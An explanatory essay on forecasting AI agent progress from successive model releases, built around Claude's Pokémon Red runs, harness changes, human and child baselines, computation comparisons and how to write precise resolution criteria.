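# Forecasting AI agent progress from successive model releases

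## The forecasting problem and the Pokémon record

Companies that build large language models release them in series, and a new version usually gets further than the last on the same tasks. Forecasting from successive releases means using the record of how far each version got to predict when one will finish a task, or do it as well as a person would. The record is often short, and the test conditions tend to change as it grows, so forecasting takes more than extending a straight line through past results.

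One record of this kind has a known outcome. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began streaming a Claude model's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Nintendo game made for children. In March 2025 a close observer of the stream concluded that the model played worse than a six-year-old. A later Claude model finished the game in May 2026. Anyone watching in the spring of 2025 could have tried to forecast that date.

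### How a language model plays a game

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly observes, decides, and acts through tools. David Hershey built the stream Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project at Anthropic to see how Claude coped with very long tasks. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, which draws on an interview with him, describes what viewers saw in spring 2025. The model wrote a paragraph of reasoning (for example, that it had met a wild Zubat and should flee to save its strength), pressed one button, and looked at the screen again. Each such round is a step. Other accounts of the stream use "action", "turn" or "message" for roughly the same thing.

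The model can reach the game only through a harness, the software that supplies its observations, tools, memory and instructions. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a developer's write-up of one such harness, lists three tools: one updates a file of notes, one presses the buttons, and one finds a path to given coordinates. Hershey's harness also laid an overlay on the picture and read some facts directly from the game's memory, because Claude was poor at making out pixel art. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* says that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own." Hershey told Engadget that if he had programmed a route through the game, he would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did.

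A release is one published version of a model family, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a run is one model's attempt at the game from a fresh start. Hershey usually returned to the game with each major release, so a run can end when the model finishes the game, when Hershey gives up on it, or when a newer model takes over the stream before the old one finishes.

A milestone is a checkable event on the way to the goal, and *Pokémon Red* has many. The player starts in a house in Pallet Town, wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders, crosses a cave named Victory Road, and then faces the Elite Four and the Champion. Along the way, the player goes through mazes such as Viridian Forest before the first badge, Mt. Moon before the second, and Rock Tunnel on the usual way from the third to the fourth. Later mazes include the Rocket Hideout under Celadon City, the Silph Co. office tower, the Safari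 Zone and a ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island. Several of these open only after the player has found a certain object or talked to a certain character. In Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University explained that ordinary benchmarks grade single answers to single questions, while the game lets researchers follow a model's decisions towards one goal over a long period, which is closer to the work that people want agents to do.

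### The position in March 2025

Anthropic published the Pokémon record to date on 24 February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chart in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) plots milestones reached against number of interactions for 3.7 Sonnet and its Sonnet predecessors. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the starting house, and The Information reported that it could not get the game going. According to Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?*, the June 2024 version kept trying to run from battles that do not allow it, got stuck in a corner, and wrote a letter formally requesting a reset. The October 2024 upgrade beat the player's rival and left Pallet Town but stalled in Viridian Forest, according to a blog post on the chart by the headset maker VIVE. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further than its predecessors and won three badges.

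Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), the best-known assessment of the public stream, appeared within weeks. Bradshaw accepted Anthropic's chart but pointed out that its horizontal axis counts actions. On the stream, the model took about 12,000 actions in 48 hours. At that pace, the 35,000 actions it needed to earn the three badges would take perhaps 140 hours, while he estimated that the average human finishes the whole game in 26. He judged the model "worse than a 6-year-old", which some of his readers thought was unfair to the model or overestimated six-year-olds.

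Bradshaw's diagnosis matters more to a forecaster than the verdict. He thought Claude was decent at short-term reasoning, such as choosing moves in a battle, and attributed its trouble to poor memory and "executive function", by which he meant goals, prioritization and attention. In one run, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon and later failed because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. It kept visiting the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. In the next run, it lost a battle in Mt. Moon, reappeared outside the cave, concluded that it had already got through, and deleted its notes on the route.

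Forecasters had four releases to consider, each better than the one before, and an informed critic, Bradshaw, who said that all four lacked something basic. A forecaster could extrapolate from Claude's progress, which had gone from being unable to leave a house to winning three of the eight badges in about a year, and expect it to finish the game in perhaps one or two more releases. Another who accepted Bradshaw's diagnosis could answer that badges won by half-random wandering were weak evidence about the harder mazes ahead, and that nobody had shown planning to improve at the same rate. Bradshaw granted that 3.7 did much better than 3.5 and thought a little more planning ability would carry Claude through the game with ease, but he doubted that planning would come without some new paradigm. Hershey was also unsure, telling Engadget that a tiny set of added skills might be enough for Claude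 to beat the game, or that the next model's performance might depend on things he did not yet understand.

### The record, release by release

The dates in the table are release dates, except for Opus 4.7, where the date is when it finished. A dash means the sources give no figure. From 3.7 Sonnet on, the entries describe public runs on the stream unless otherwise noted.

| Release | Date | Furthest milestone | Steps or hours | How it ended |
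|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | March 2024 | None; never left the first house | — | Stuck at the start |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | First battles, Pallet Town | — | Stuck in a corner; asked for a reset |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | Viridian Forest | — | Stalled in the forest |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Third badge | About 35,000 steps on Anthropic's chart; about 61,000 in a public run | No public run entered Rock Tunnel; Hershey abandoned one at 35,000 steps |
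| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No new story milestone | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Celadon City, with three badges | Rock Tunnel by about 38,000 steps; Lavender Town by 52,279 | Reset by 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No new story milestone | — | Newer release took over |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No new story milestone | — | Newer release took over |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Eighth badge, Victory Road | About 230,000 steps | Stuck in the boulder puzzles; reset for Opus 4.6 |
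| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there | Stuck for months; Opus 4.7 took over |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Finished *Pokémon Red* | — | Success |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Finished *Pokémon FireRed* in Anthropic's own run | — | Success |

Most of the table's information on the last three Opus models comes from *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). A friend of Bradshaw's, a long-time viewer, wrote most of the post, and Bradshaw edited it. The friend did not consider Opus 4.7 a big leap over its two predecessors. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road that the player has to push boulders onto, while the earlier two models could not see them reliably. In the friend's account, several modest improvements had finally added up to a win. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the sister game *Pokémon Blue* a year earlier,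 in May 2025, but with a stronger harness.

The middle of the table conflicts with Bradshaw's own summary of the period. When Opus 4.5 arrived, he wrote that Claude had made no real progress in *Red* since 3.7 Sonnet, and he counted Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 as failures to improve. But Manifold's play-money market on the Opus 4 run, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), recorded several firsts. Opus 4 got further than any previous run when it entered Rock Tunnel. It spent more than 50 hours there, came out at Lavender Town and went on to Celadon City.

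The two accounts are consistent because they measure progress differently. 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 both earned three badges, but Opus 4 got two towns further on the map. Bradshaw's account agrees with this more than his summary suggests, since he names the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym as the obstacles that held these models up for months, and both are in Celadon City, on the far side of Rock Tunnel. Opus 4 therefore made a small but real advance over 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was flat only from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, a period of about six months rather than nine.

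Speed is a third measure of progress. A public run by 3.7 Sonnet took the third badge at around step 61,000, according to Manifold, and Opus 4 had it before step 50,000. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Opus 4.6 had three badges by step 14,000. At the same step count, Sonnet 3.5 was still stuck in the second town. Changes to the harness account for an unknown part of that gain. Still, a forecaster who tracked only the furthest milestone in 2025 would have missed that the models were reaching their stopping point faster.

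The sources number the runs inconsistently. Bradshaw's second run ended at 35,000 steps with two badges, while the market's "second run" beat the third gym leader near step 61,000, so they cannot be the same run. The market's count probably leaves out an early test run that Bradshaw includes, which would make its second run his third. Because of this inconsistency, the table lists runs by release.

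The figure of 112,000 steps has also caused confusion, because it has been attributed both to Opus 4.7's whole run and to Opus 4.5's time in a single building. The second attribution is correct. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* breaks the Opus 4.5 run down by obstacle: 29,000 steps before Silph Co., just over 50,000 inside it, 8,000 in the Safari Zone and 112,000 in the Cinnabar mansion. These add up to about 199,000. The run stood at about 230,000 steps in Victory Road, which leaves about 31,000 for the rest. The post gives no total for Opus 4.7, and the table leaves that cell empty. Putting 112,000 there would distort a fitted curve, because the model that finished the game would appear to have needed almost four times as many steps as Opus 4.6 needed to reach its last obstacle.

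The Fable 5 row also needs a caution. It does not extend the series on quite the same task, because *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of *Red*, with the same story but redrawn graphics. Anthropic's time-lapse, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, shows a complete playthrough from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or other information about the state of the game. Anthropic gave no step count, cost or number of attempts. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* criticizes that omission and reports an independent attempt in July 2026, using a custom harness kept about as thin as possible. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run was stopped at 2,000 turns, on the road to Mt. Moon. This supports the opening stretch of Anthropic's claim, but the rest still depends on the video.

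In a later success, a program called Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 coached it by rewriting the options Jev could choose from whenever it got stuck. This run does not count as another row in the record, because Claude was not the player and Jev is not a language model.

### From the record to a forecast

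A forecaster with only the first four rows would first have to decide which threshold to forecast, because finishing the game and playing as well as a child are different events, and the table gives dates only for the first. The next question is whether the runs are comparable, since Hershey changed the harness between releases and a step in 2026 could include more button presses than a step in 2025. The forecaster would also have to allow for luck, because most releases got one long public run, and a single discarded item or chance discovery can change the timing of such a run by weeks. After that, it makes sense to look for the bottleneck, the required obstacle or missing ability that accounts for most of the time or most of the failures. For Opus 4.6, it was a handful of boulder puzzles at the very end. A curve is worth extending only after this work, and it still needs to be checked against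 a base rate, meaning how long comparable gaps have stayed open on other tasks. The forecast should be a probability with a date, recorded before the outcome is known.

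## Defining a child's level and writing the question

In March 2025, Bradshaw judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. It is hard to forecast when that would stop being true without knowing which child he meant, what the child and the model have to do, what help each may have, and how long each gets. Bradshaw gave an age and a number of hours, but the hours did not come from six-year-olds, and much of the argument under his post was about that mismatch.

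### Where the 26 hours come from

The 26-hour figure for *Pokémon Red* comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them. Commenters under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* objected that the figure covers only people who finished the game and reported a time. One doubted that even half of the people who have played a Pokémon game completed it.

How much this matters depends on how many players give up. Suppose a share *p* of players finish, and the quitters would all have been slower than the slowest finisher. The median player among everyone who started is then at the 0.5/*p* quantile of the finishers' times. If 60% finish, that is the 83rd percentile, which is much slower than the finishers' median. If fewer than half finish, the median player has no finishing time.

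HowLongToBeat's *Pokémon FireRed and LeafGreen* lists 2.4% of players of the remake as "retired". At that rate the correction for players who quit is negligible, since the median player who starts the game would be at the 51st percentile of those who finish. But people who log their games on a website are enthusiasts, so their persistence is poor evidence of how likely a child with a new copy is to finish.

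Other sites' figures differ from the 26 hours. Stash's *Pokémon Red Version* gives 9 hours 38 minutes for the main story, based on ten answers. RAWG's *Pokémon Red, Blue, Yellow* gives an average playtime of 33 hours, which may not be the time needed to finish the game. None of these figures comes with the players' ages.

Bradshaw accepted part of the criticism but replied that Claude was committed to finishing and knew a great deal about Pokémon, so players who tried hard enough to finish were a reasonable comparison. His critic answered that this group still leaves out anyone who tried hard and failed. Bradshaw's defence makes 26 hours a usable figure for a keen, well-informed player, but it gives no reason to think that a six-year-old would finish that quickly.

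### Children get stuck too

One commenter remembered playing *Red* at eight or nine and being unable to leave the first room, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave, the player has to stand on the carpet and press down. The commenter said so many children missed this that the makers of *FireRed* redrew the rug to stick out. The commenter also repeated stories from Reddit about a player who mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall, and another who thought the game was lost when their whole team fainted at Mt. Moon and deleted the save file.

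These memories show that getting stuck somewhere silly does not by itself put a player below a child's level. But we can't tell from them how often children get stuck, because people tend to remember and post the funny cases.

Bradshaw replied that children get unstuck by trying new things and learning from their mistakes. Another commenter, who had played games as a child without knowing English, recalled that after failing the same way about five times, you suspect something is wrong and do something else. If that is typical, players should be compared by how long they stay stuck, and Claude's 78 hours in Mt. Moon look very bad. But this is also recollection, and a different commenter in the thread, who was given *Pokémon Silver* in Japanese at about six, had a contrary experience. The child played reasonably well until a character blocked a bridge, couldn't read what the character wanted,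 tried some ways around and gave up. A six-year-old who reads poorly could fail in the same kind of place where Claude failed to talk to Bill.

Children could also get help that Claude could not. They could ask a parent, borrow a friend's guidebook or, for some games, call a hotline. But Claude had read walkthroughs in training, which is a reason to compare it with a player who has read them too. According to one commenter, Hershey instructed Claude in 2025 not to trust this knowledge, because it often did more harm than good.

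The commenter who had been stuck in the first room later wrote that they would have had little to complain about if the claim had been "worse than a 9 year old". So a good part of the dispute was about whether to compare the model to a six-year-old or a nine-year-old. Someone else suggested streaming a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been better evidence than the anecdotes, but nobody in the thread did this.

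### Four thresholds

Even with the age settled, "as well as a child" could mean at least four things.

| Threshold | Human figure | Claude's position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the game at all | None needed | Opus 4.7 met it in May 2026 |
| Finish within twice the human hours | 26 hours for *Red*, 29½ for *FireRed* | No documented case on *Red*; Fable 5 may have met it on *FireRed* in June 2026 |
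| Finish in as few actions | No count of a child's button presses | Nobody can tell yet |
| Finish with as little computation | A rough estimate for a child's brain | Disputable for Fable 5 on *FireRed* |

Finishing at all is the easiest threshold to check, but it is the weakest evidence of a child's level of play because a run of several months counts as much as a run of a week. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, nearly sixteen times the 26 hours, so it met this threshold but would fail any strict version of the second.

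Action counts are hard to compare because one step can contain several button presses. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps, against 18,184 for the company's earlier model o3. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call, so its 1,785 turns to the first badge come to nearly 6,000 presses. To compare that number with a child's, someone would first have to log the child's presses.

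### Counting computation

The fourth threshold comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists her among the entrants in a survey of AI forecasts. In January 2026, she forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game "at least as well as a typical ten year old". Her forecast required that the model have no special training for the game and that its harness give no more help than Hershey's.

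In August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that this had already happened. She wrote that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours, which seemed close to what a ten-year-old would need, but that the child's brain would do much more computation than the model in that time. She estimated about 10¹⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second for the child and perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes) for a frontier model. She is interested in game play mainly as a test of how well an agent learns while playing, so she thinks the fairest comparison is how much computation each player needs to reach the same performance.

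Cotra's two numbers are in different units, and comparing them requires a token count, which she does not give. Token counts from the independent test of Fable 5 can be used instead. The model ran for 2,000 turns in 6 hours 45 minutes, and a typical turn added about 1,070 new tokens to about 18,700 that the model had already processed and cached. It therefore processed about 88 new tokens per second. By Cotra's figures, a model would have to process 2,500 per second to match the child.

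Over 50 hours, the model uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A child who finished in 30 hours would use about 1.1 × 10²⁰, or 17 times as much. If the model recomputed all the stored tokens at every turn, the two totals would be roughly equal. So the arithmetic supports Cotra, if her inputs are right.

The 50-hour figure is the weakest input. Cotra cites no source for it, and Anthropic did not give a duration when it announced the run. She also describes it once as gameplay and once as wall-clock time. In the independent test, the game's clock advanced only about 19 minutes during the 6 hours 45 minutes of real time. If the 50 hours came from the game's clock in a similar setup, the real time would be over 1,000 hours, and the model's total would rise to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly more than the child's.

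Cotra gives only a single value for the brain. If the true value were 10¹⁴, the seventeenfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold, and at 10¹³ the child would have the advantage. Her comparison also omits the computation used in training the model and in the child's first ten years. These omissions would matter less if both players had learned the game during the run, but a model trained on walkthroughs can reproduce some of what a child has to find out.

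The January forecast also had a different budget. In a footnote, Cotra wrote that in ambiguous cases she imagined the AI spending about what it would cost to pay a human for the same task. Thirty hours of human play at $20 an hour would cost $600, but the independent tester guessed that a full playthrough would cost a low four-figure dollar sum. Fable 5 might well exceed a budget measured in money while staying within one measured in computation. Cotra openly gave sensible reasons for using computation, but she chose that measure after seeing the result, and the January wording left her free to do so.

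### Testing actual children

Bradshaw's six-year-old and Cotra's ten-year-old were not based on tests of actual children. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) did test children, using picture puzzles that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. They gave 20 puzzles to four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, allowed each group one 45-minute class period, and compared the results with those of several leading models.

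The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the paper's chart. Three-year-olds scored about 40%, six-year-olds 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 45%, GPT-5.2 20% and Claude Opus 4.5 12%.

This baseline is much better than HowLongToBeat's because the children's ages are known, there is a time limit, and the sample isn't limited to children who succeeded and chose to report a score. But it is still small. All the children came from one school, and Chen and colleagues warn that results may differ elsewhere. There were only 20 puzzles, each worth five percentage points, so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by one puzzle and trailed the six-year-olds by four. The full benchmark has 388 questions and gives steadier scores (49.7% for Gemini, 14.2% for Opus 4.5, 94.1% for 16 adults with university degrees),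 but no children took it. The scores also date from January 2026, before Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

A forecaster who asks when Claude will reach "a child's level" has to define that level for a specific task, because there is no general one. Opus 4.5 scored far below three-year-olds on these puzzles, but in the same period it won all eight badges in *Pokémon Red*, which hardly any three-year-old could do.

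A comparable study for Pokémon would recruit perhaps 20 ten-year-olds who can read the game's text and have never played it. The researchers would withhold guides and record each child's hours and button presses. They would keep children who quit in the data as censored runs, meaning that finishing would have taken longer than the time they played. Nobody in this debate has offered such a study, possibly because 30 hours per child would add up to 600 hours of supervised play.

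### Rewriting a vague question

One commenter on Bradshaw's post predicted that *Pokémon Red* would be beaten in under three months. Gemini beat *Blue*, which has nearly the same story and map, two months after the post. The prediction was correct if any model, either version and any harness count, but it was about a year too early if the commenter meant Claude playing *Red* on Hershey's stream.

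Resolution criteria prevent this kind of argument. They are rules, fixed before the outcome is known, for deciding whether the event happened. Take the vague question "Will Claude soon play Pokémon as well as a child?" A forecaster in March 2025 could have rewritten it like this:

> Will a Claude model finish *Pokémon Red* within 52 hours, in a run that ends by 31 December 2026?

- Any Claude version that Anthropic has released to the public is eligible. One version must play the whole game from a new save, and only its first three runs count.
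- Finishing means beating the Champion. *Blue* counts as the same game, but *FireRed* and other remakes do not.
- The limit of 52 hours is twice HowLongToBeat's figure and stands in for a ten-year-old. It stays fixed even if better data on children appear.
- The clock measures real time, including the model's thinking, from the first button press to the Champion's defeat. It stops only for technical outages.
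- The harness may supply screenshots in any form, facts read from the game's memory, a notes file and a tool that finds a path across the visible screen. It may not supply maps of unseen areas, walkthroughs or programs written for particular puzzles, and nobody may give the model hints during the run.
- A qualifying run needs a public log, a video with a running clock, or a statement from Anthropic that gives the hours, the tools and the number of attempts.
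- If no run qualifies by the deadline, the answer is no. A judge named in advance settles anything that these rules do not cover.

The 52-hour limit is arbitrary, and another forecaster might reasonably pick 40 or 100, but it cannot change once the results come in. Under these rules, Opus 4.7 does not qualify because its run took months. Fable 5's 50 hours would be within the limit, but it played *FireRed*, and nobody has documented the hours. The question is therefore still open in October 2026, while the simpler "Will Claude finish *Pokémon Red* by 31 December 2026?" resolved yes in May.

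The rewritten question does not control for what the model remembers from walkthroughs. A forecaster who cares about learning, as Cotra does, would need a game that the model cannot have read about. The experiment in *The Brave Wanderer* used one candidate, a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026. HowLongToBeat's 26-hour figure would not apply to that game, so the forecaster would first have to time some children playing it.

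## Making successive releases comparable

The rewritten question allows only one game and one kind of harness, but both changed over the record a forecaster would use to answer it. A newer release may reach a milestone in fewer steps because the model is better, but also because each step contains more button presses, Hershey added a tool, or the model remembers more of the game's walkthroughs. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the models themselves improved has to account for these other causes.

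### Choosing a unit

Most accounts of the stream report steps, which are easy to count but can contain different numbers of button presses. In the Opus 4.7 run, the model could queue more presses in one step than its predecessors. It could also press A several times in one step during dialogue and in menus, so running away from a wild Pokémon took fewer steps. One viewer guessed that Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if measured in presses, but nobody has published those counts.

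Models also use the same allowance differently. Qingze Hu, the hobbyist who ran the independent test of Fable 5, told every model on his harness to send between one and five button presses at a time. He reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Fable 5 sent more than one press in 85% of its calls, and that Opus 4.8 never sent more than three. A Qwen model he ran locally sent a single press 60% of the time.

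Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, count individual button presses, so a call in which the model sends A, A and Down counts as three. This lets them compare a harness that allows one press per step with one that sends presses in batches.

Press counts would be a better measure of Claude's speed too, but they leave out a model's improvement at safely committing to, say, five presses without looking at the screen again. Hershey presumably allowed longer queues because Opus 4.7 could use them, whereas an older model might only have made its mistakes faster. Both presses and steps are worth logging.

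Hours and cost matter to anyone paying for a run, but they vary for reasons that have little to do with how well the model plays. Hours depend on how fast the company's servers respond and on whether the game waits for the model. The public Claude, Gemini and GPT projects pause the game between actions, while Hu let the game keep running. Cost depends on list prices and on how the harness sends its requests. Hu once made a one-line mistake that lost him the discount on text the model had already processed, and he puts the loss at 24% of a run's cost.

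The choice of unit can change the ranking. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition to reach and beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, a 2004 video game. The winner, Heatz, used a small neural network trained for the task and finished in 40 minutes and 1,608 steps. A team called Deepest, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, came fifth in just over two hours but took 649 steps, the fewest of any team that finished.

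Milestones avoid these problems, but players can reach many of them in different orders. Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps outside Erika's Gym without finding the way in, left to do the Rocket Hideout, and came back more than 13,000 steps later. A count of "steps to Erika's badge" would include the whole detour in the gym's total. Opus 4.7 switched between tasks even more often. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, although the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

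A forecaster can avoid most of this by using milestones that the game makes players reach in a fixed order. Victory Road, for example, opens only to a player with all eight badges. For milestones whose order can vary, counting how many a model has reached after a given number of button presses is safer than timing each one separately.

### What changed in Claude's harness

Hershey changed the harness often. These are the known changes most likely to matter, with the run by which each was in place.

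| Run | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Support for crossing water; labels marking spinner tiles as obstacles; a wait for the character to stop spinning before each screenshot | Several tailored prompts |
| Opus 4.7 | A tool for zooming in on part of the screen; a store of screenshots to refer back to; longer queues of presses; repeated A presses in dialogue and menus | The critic model; visual hints; some general advice in the prompt; limits on memory files |
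| Fable 5 on *FireRed* | None known | Maps, navigation aids and game-state information |

The changes in the first row affected the Rocket Hideout, where earlier releases had stalled. Its floor is full of spinner tiles, which send the player sliding. The new labels and the wait made it easier, though Opus 4.5 still spent about 9,000 steps stuck on one set of arrows. The harness therefore partly explains why Opus 4.5 got through, but nobody knows how much.

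The tools added for Opus 4.7 are easier to judge. Hershey probably meant the zoom tool to help with the floor switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming in. The stored screenshots helped a little, for instance when the model recognized a Pokémon Center it had mistaken for a shop. One viewer thought the repeated A presses mattered more than the zoom tool, because they reduced how much of the model's context window each random battle in Victory Road used.

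The removals probably made the game harder. The critic was a second Claude that regularly reviewed the player's actions to help keep it from getting stuck. Opus 4.7 therefore had better tools than the early releases but less supervision, and it isn't obvious which set of changes had the larger effect.

Whether a forecaster should remove the effect of the harness depends on the question. "Will Claude finish the game on Hershey's stream?" allows any tools he adds next year, so past improvements to the harness belong in the trend. For a question that limits the harness, like the 52-hour one, the forecaster needs the trend for the model alone.

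### The Gemini and GPT runs

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* a year before Claude finished *Red*, but the harness is a good reason to doubt that Google's model was a year ahead, or that Claude was also about to finish in 2025.

Gemini played in a community-built project, Gemini Plays Pokémon, which its developers describe in *Continual Harness*. A person watched it play and rewrote the harness as problems appeared. For *Blue*, the harness included hand-written specialist sub-agents (separate calls to a model, each with its own instructions). One was for boulder puzzles like those that held up Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

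Around March 2026, the same project finished *Blue* with a much simpler harness, similar to Claude's, without the minimap or the specialists. Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs, so the two harnesses don't match exactly. But if they are close enough to compare, Gemini's lead over Claude was about two months rather than a year.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first win at *Blue* took 106,505 steps and 813 hours, but Karten, Grigsby and colleagues give 406 hours for the same model and game. Their figure probably comes from a later run, after the developers had finalized the harness. If so, the same model's time halved without any new release.

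OpenAI's GPT-5.1 later finished *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. Its harness was also fairly simple, but it included a navigator and a minimap that filled in as the model explored and on which the model could place markers. Gemini's original *Blue* run took 11 times as many steps but only 7.5 times as many hours, because each of GPT-5.1's steps took longer. Neither ratio measures the difference between the models alone, because the games and harnesses also differed.

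A better comparison comes from within the Gemini project. Starting with the same harness on *Crystal*, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60% fewer tokens. The biggest difference came at a lighthouse where the player has to step into a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro tried the pit after running out of safer ideas, while 2.5 Pro went in circles and spent 16,403 turns before it won the Fog Badge. Both models could write new tools as they played, so their harnesses were the same only at the start. The comparison still seems fair, because building useful tools is part of what the newer model did better.

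### One harness, several models

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues wanted to make such comparisons routine. They describe each system by five features: what information about the game it gives the model, what tools it offers, how its memory works, how it checks the results of its actions, and whether anyone trained the model specially for the task. Then they hold the harness fixed and change the model.

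Five leading models played *Pokémon Emerald* from the start to the first gym badge, all on the researchers' own harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always finished, but took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 fell between Claude and the Gemini models. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, so Flash took about 1.8 times as long. The game kept running while each model computed its next action, so the times reflect the models' speed as well as the quality of their decisions. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, needed fewer actions than Flash but took longer.

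They also varied the harness and report that without one, leading models completed effectively none of the route. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are general coding harnesses, also did poorly, even with models that succeeded with the specialized harness. Models lost track of where they were in the game and made false assumptions about what they had already done.

The finding about models without a harness didn't hold for long, or at least it depends on what counts as a harness. Two months later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a minimal harness with screenshots, a text map of the visible tiles, buttons and a generic prompt, but no lasting memory. It reached 98% of the milestones up to the third gym of *Emerald*. The text map probably helped a lot, and the game advanced by a fixed amount per decision instead of running continuously. A forecaster who drew a line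 from 0% in March to 98% in May would mostly be measuring changes in the test.

### What the model already knows

Every leading model was trained on game guides, so even a fixed harness can't separate skill from memory. Hu told Fable 5 in capital letters not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it still wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before it received that item.

To see how much this knowledge helped, Hu gave the same model and harness the fan-made game from January 2026, which has little published guidance. *The Brave Wanderer* compares 2,000 turns of this game with the 2,000 turns that Fable 5 had played on *FireRed*. In *FireRed*, the model won a badge and covered what Hu estimates to be 2.5 to 3 hours of human play. In the fan-made game, it was still on its first mission, equivalent to 40 to 60 minutes of human play. It made roughly a third of the progress at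 54% higher cost and used the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in *FireRed*.

The 3.4-fold rise in "blocked" overstates how much more often the model ran into things, because the model also wrote 80% more text in the second game. Per token, the word became only about 1.9 times as common. Hu could not count actual collisions because the harness didn't read the game's memory.

The progress estimate is rough too. Hu's ranges for human playing time allow a gap of 2.5 to 4.5 times. He played each game once, and the fan-made one opens in a warehouse maze that he calls far nastier than the start of *FireRed*. A harder map could account for much of the difference even if the model knew nothing about either game.

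Hu's earlier test on *Crystal* complicates this. Fable 5 never got past one early route in 763 turns, although it restarted the game three times. *Crystal* also has plenty of guides. Hu thinks the model remembers the game's goals but not its details. That is possible, but the route may also just have ledges that are hard to see. His results are decent evidence that knowledge of the game helps, but they are too limited to justify using "three times" as a correction factor.

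Claude models' knowledge of *Red* changed between releases, which is the main concern for a forecast based on them. If every model had known the game equally well, they would all have looked better than they would on an unfamiliar game, but the trend between them could still have been sound. Later releases knew, for example, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player can cut down, and earlier ones did not. Newer training data may even include discussions of the stream.

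Hu suggests an easy check: quiz different models on obscure facts about the game, such as which Pokémon a minor trainer leads with. The same quiz would work on successive Claude releases. If two of them score alike, better recall probably doesn't explain the newer one's progress. A check that takes more work is to run each release on a game without guides, or on *FireRed* with its map rearranged, which Hu plans to try next.

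### Joining results across harness changes

The simplest way to correct for a changed harness is to rerun an old model on the new harness. Nobody seems to have done this for Claude, mainly because full runs are long and expensive. At Hu's average of 3.7 cents per turn, the 230,000 steps of the Opus 4.5 run would cost about $8,500, though this is only a rough estimate because Hu's figure comes from a different model and harness.

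A partial rerun would be much cheaper. Someone could start Opus 4.6 from a saved game at the entrance to Victory Road and give it the tools that Opus 4.7 had. If it still got stuck, the tools alone would not explain Opus 4.7's win. Opus 4.6 would need its own notes and team from the original run, or the test would measure how well it plays with unfamiliar ones. Anthropic would also have to still offer the model.

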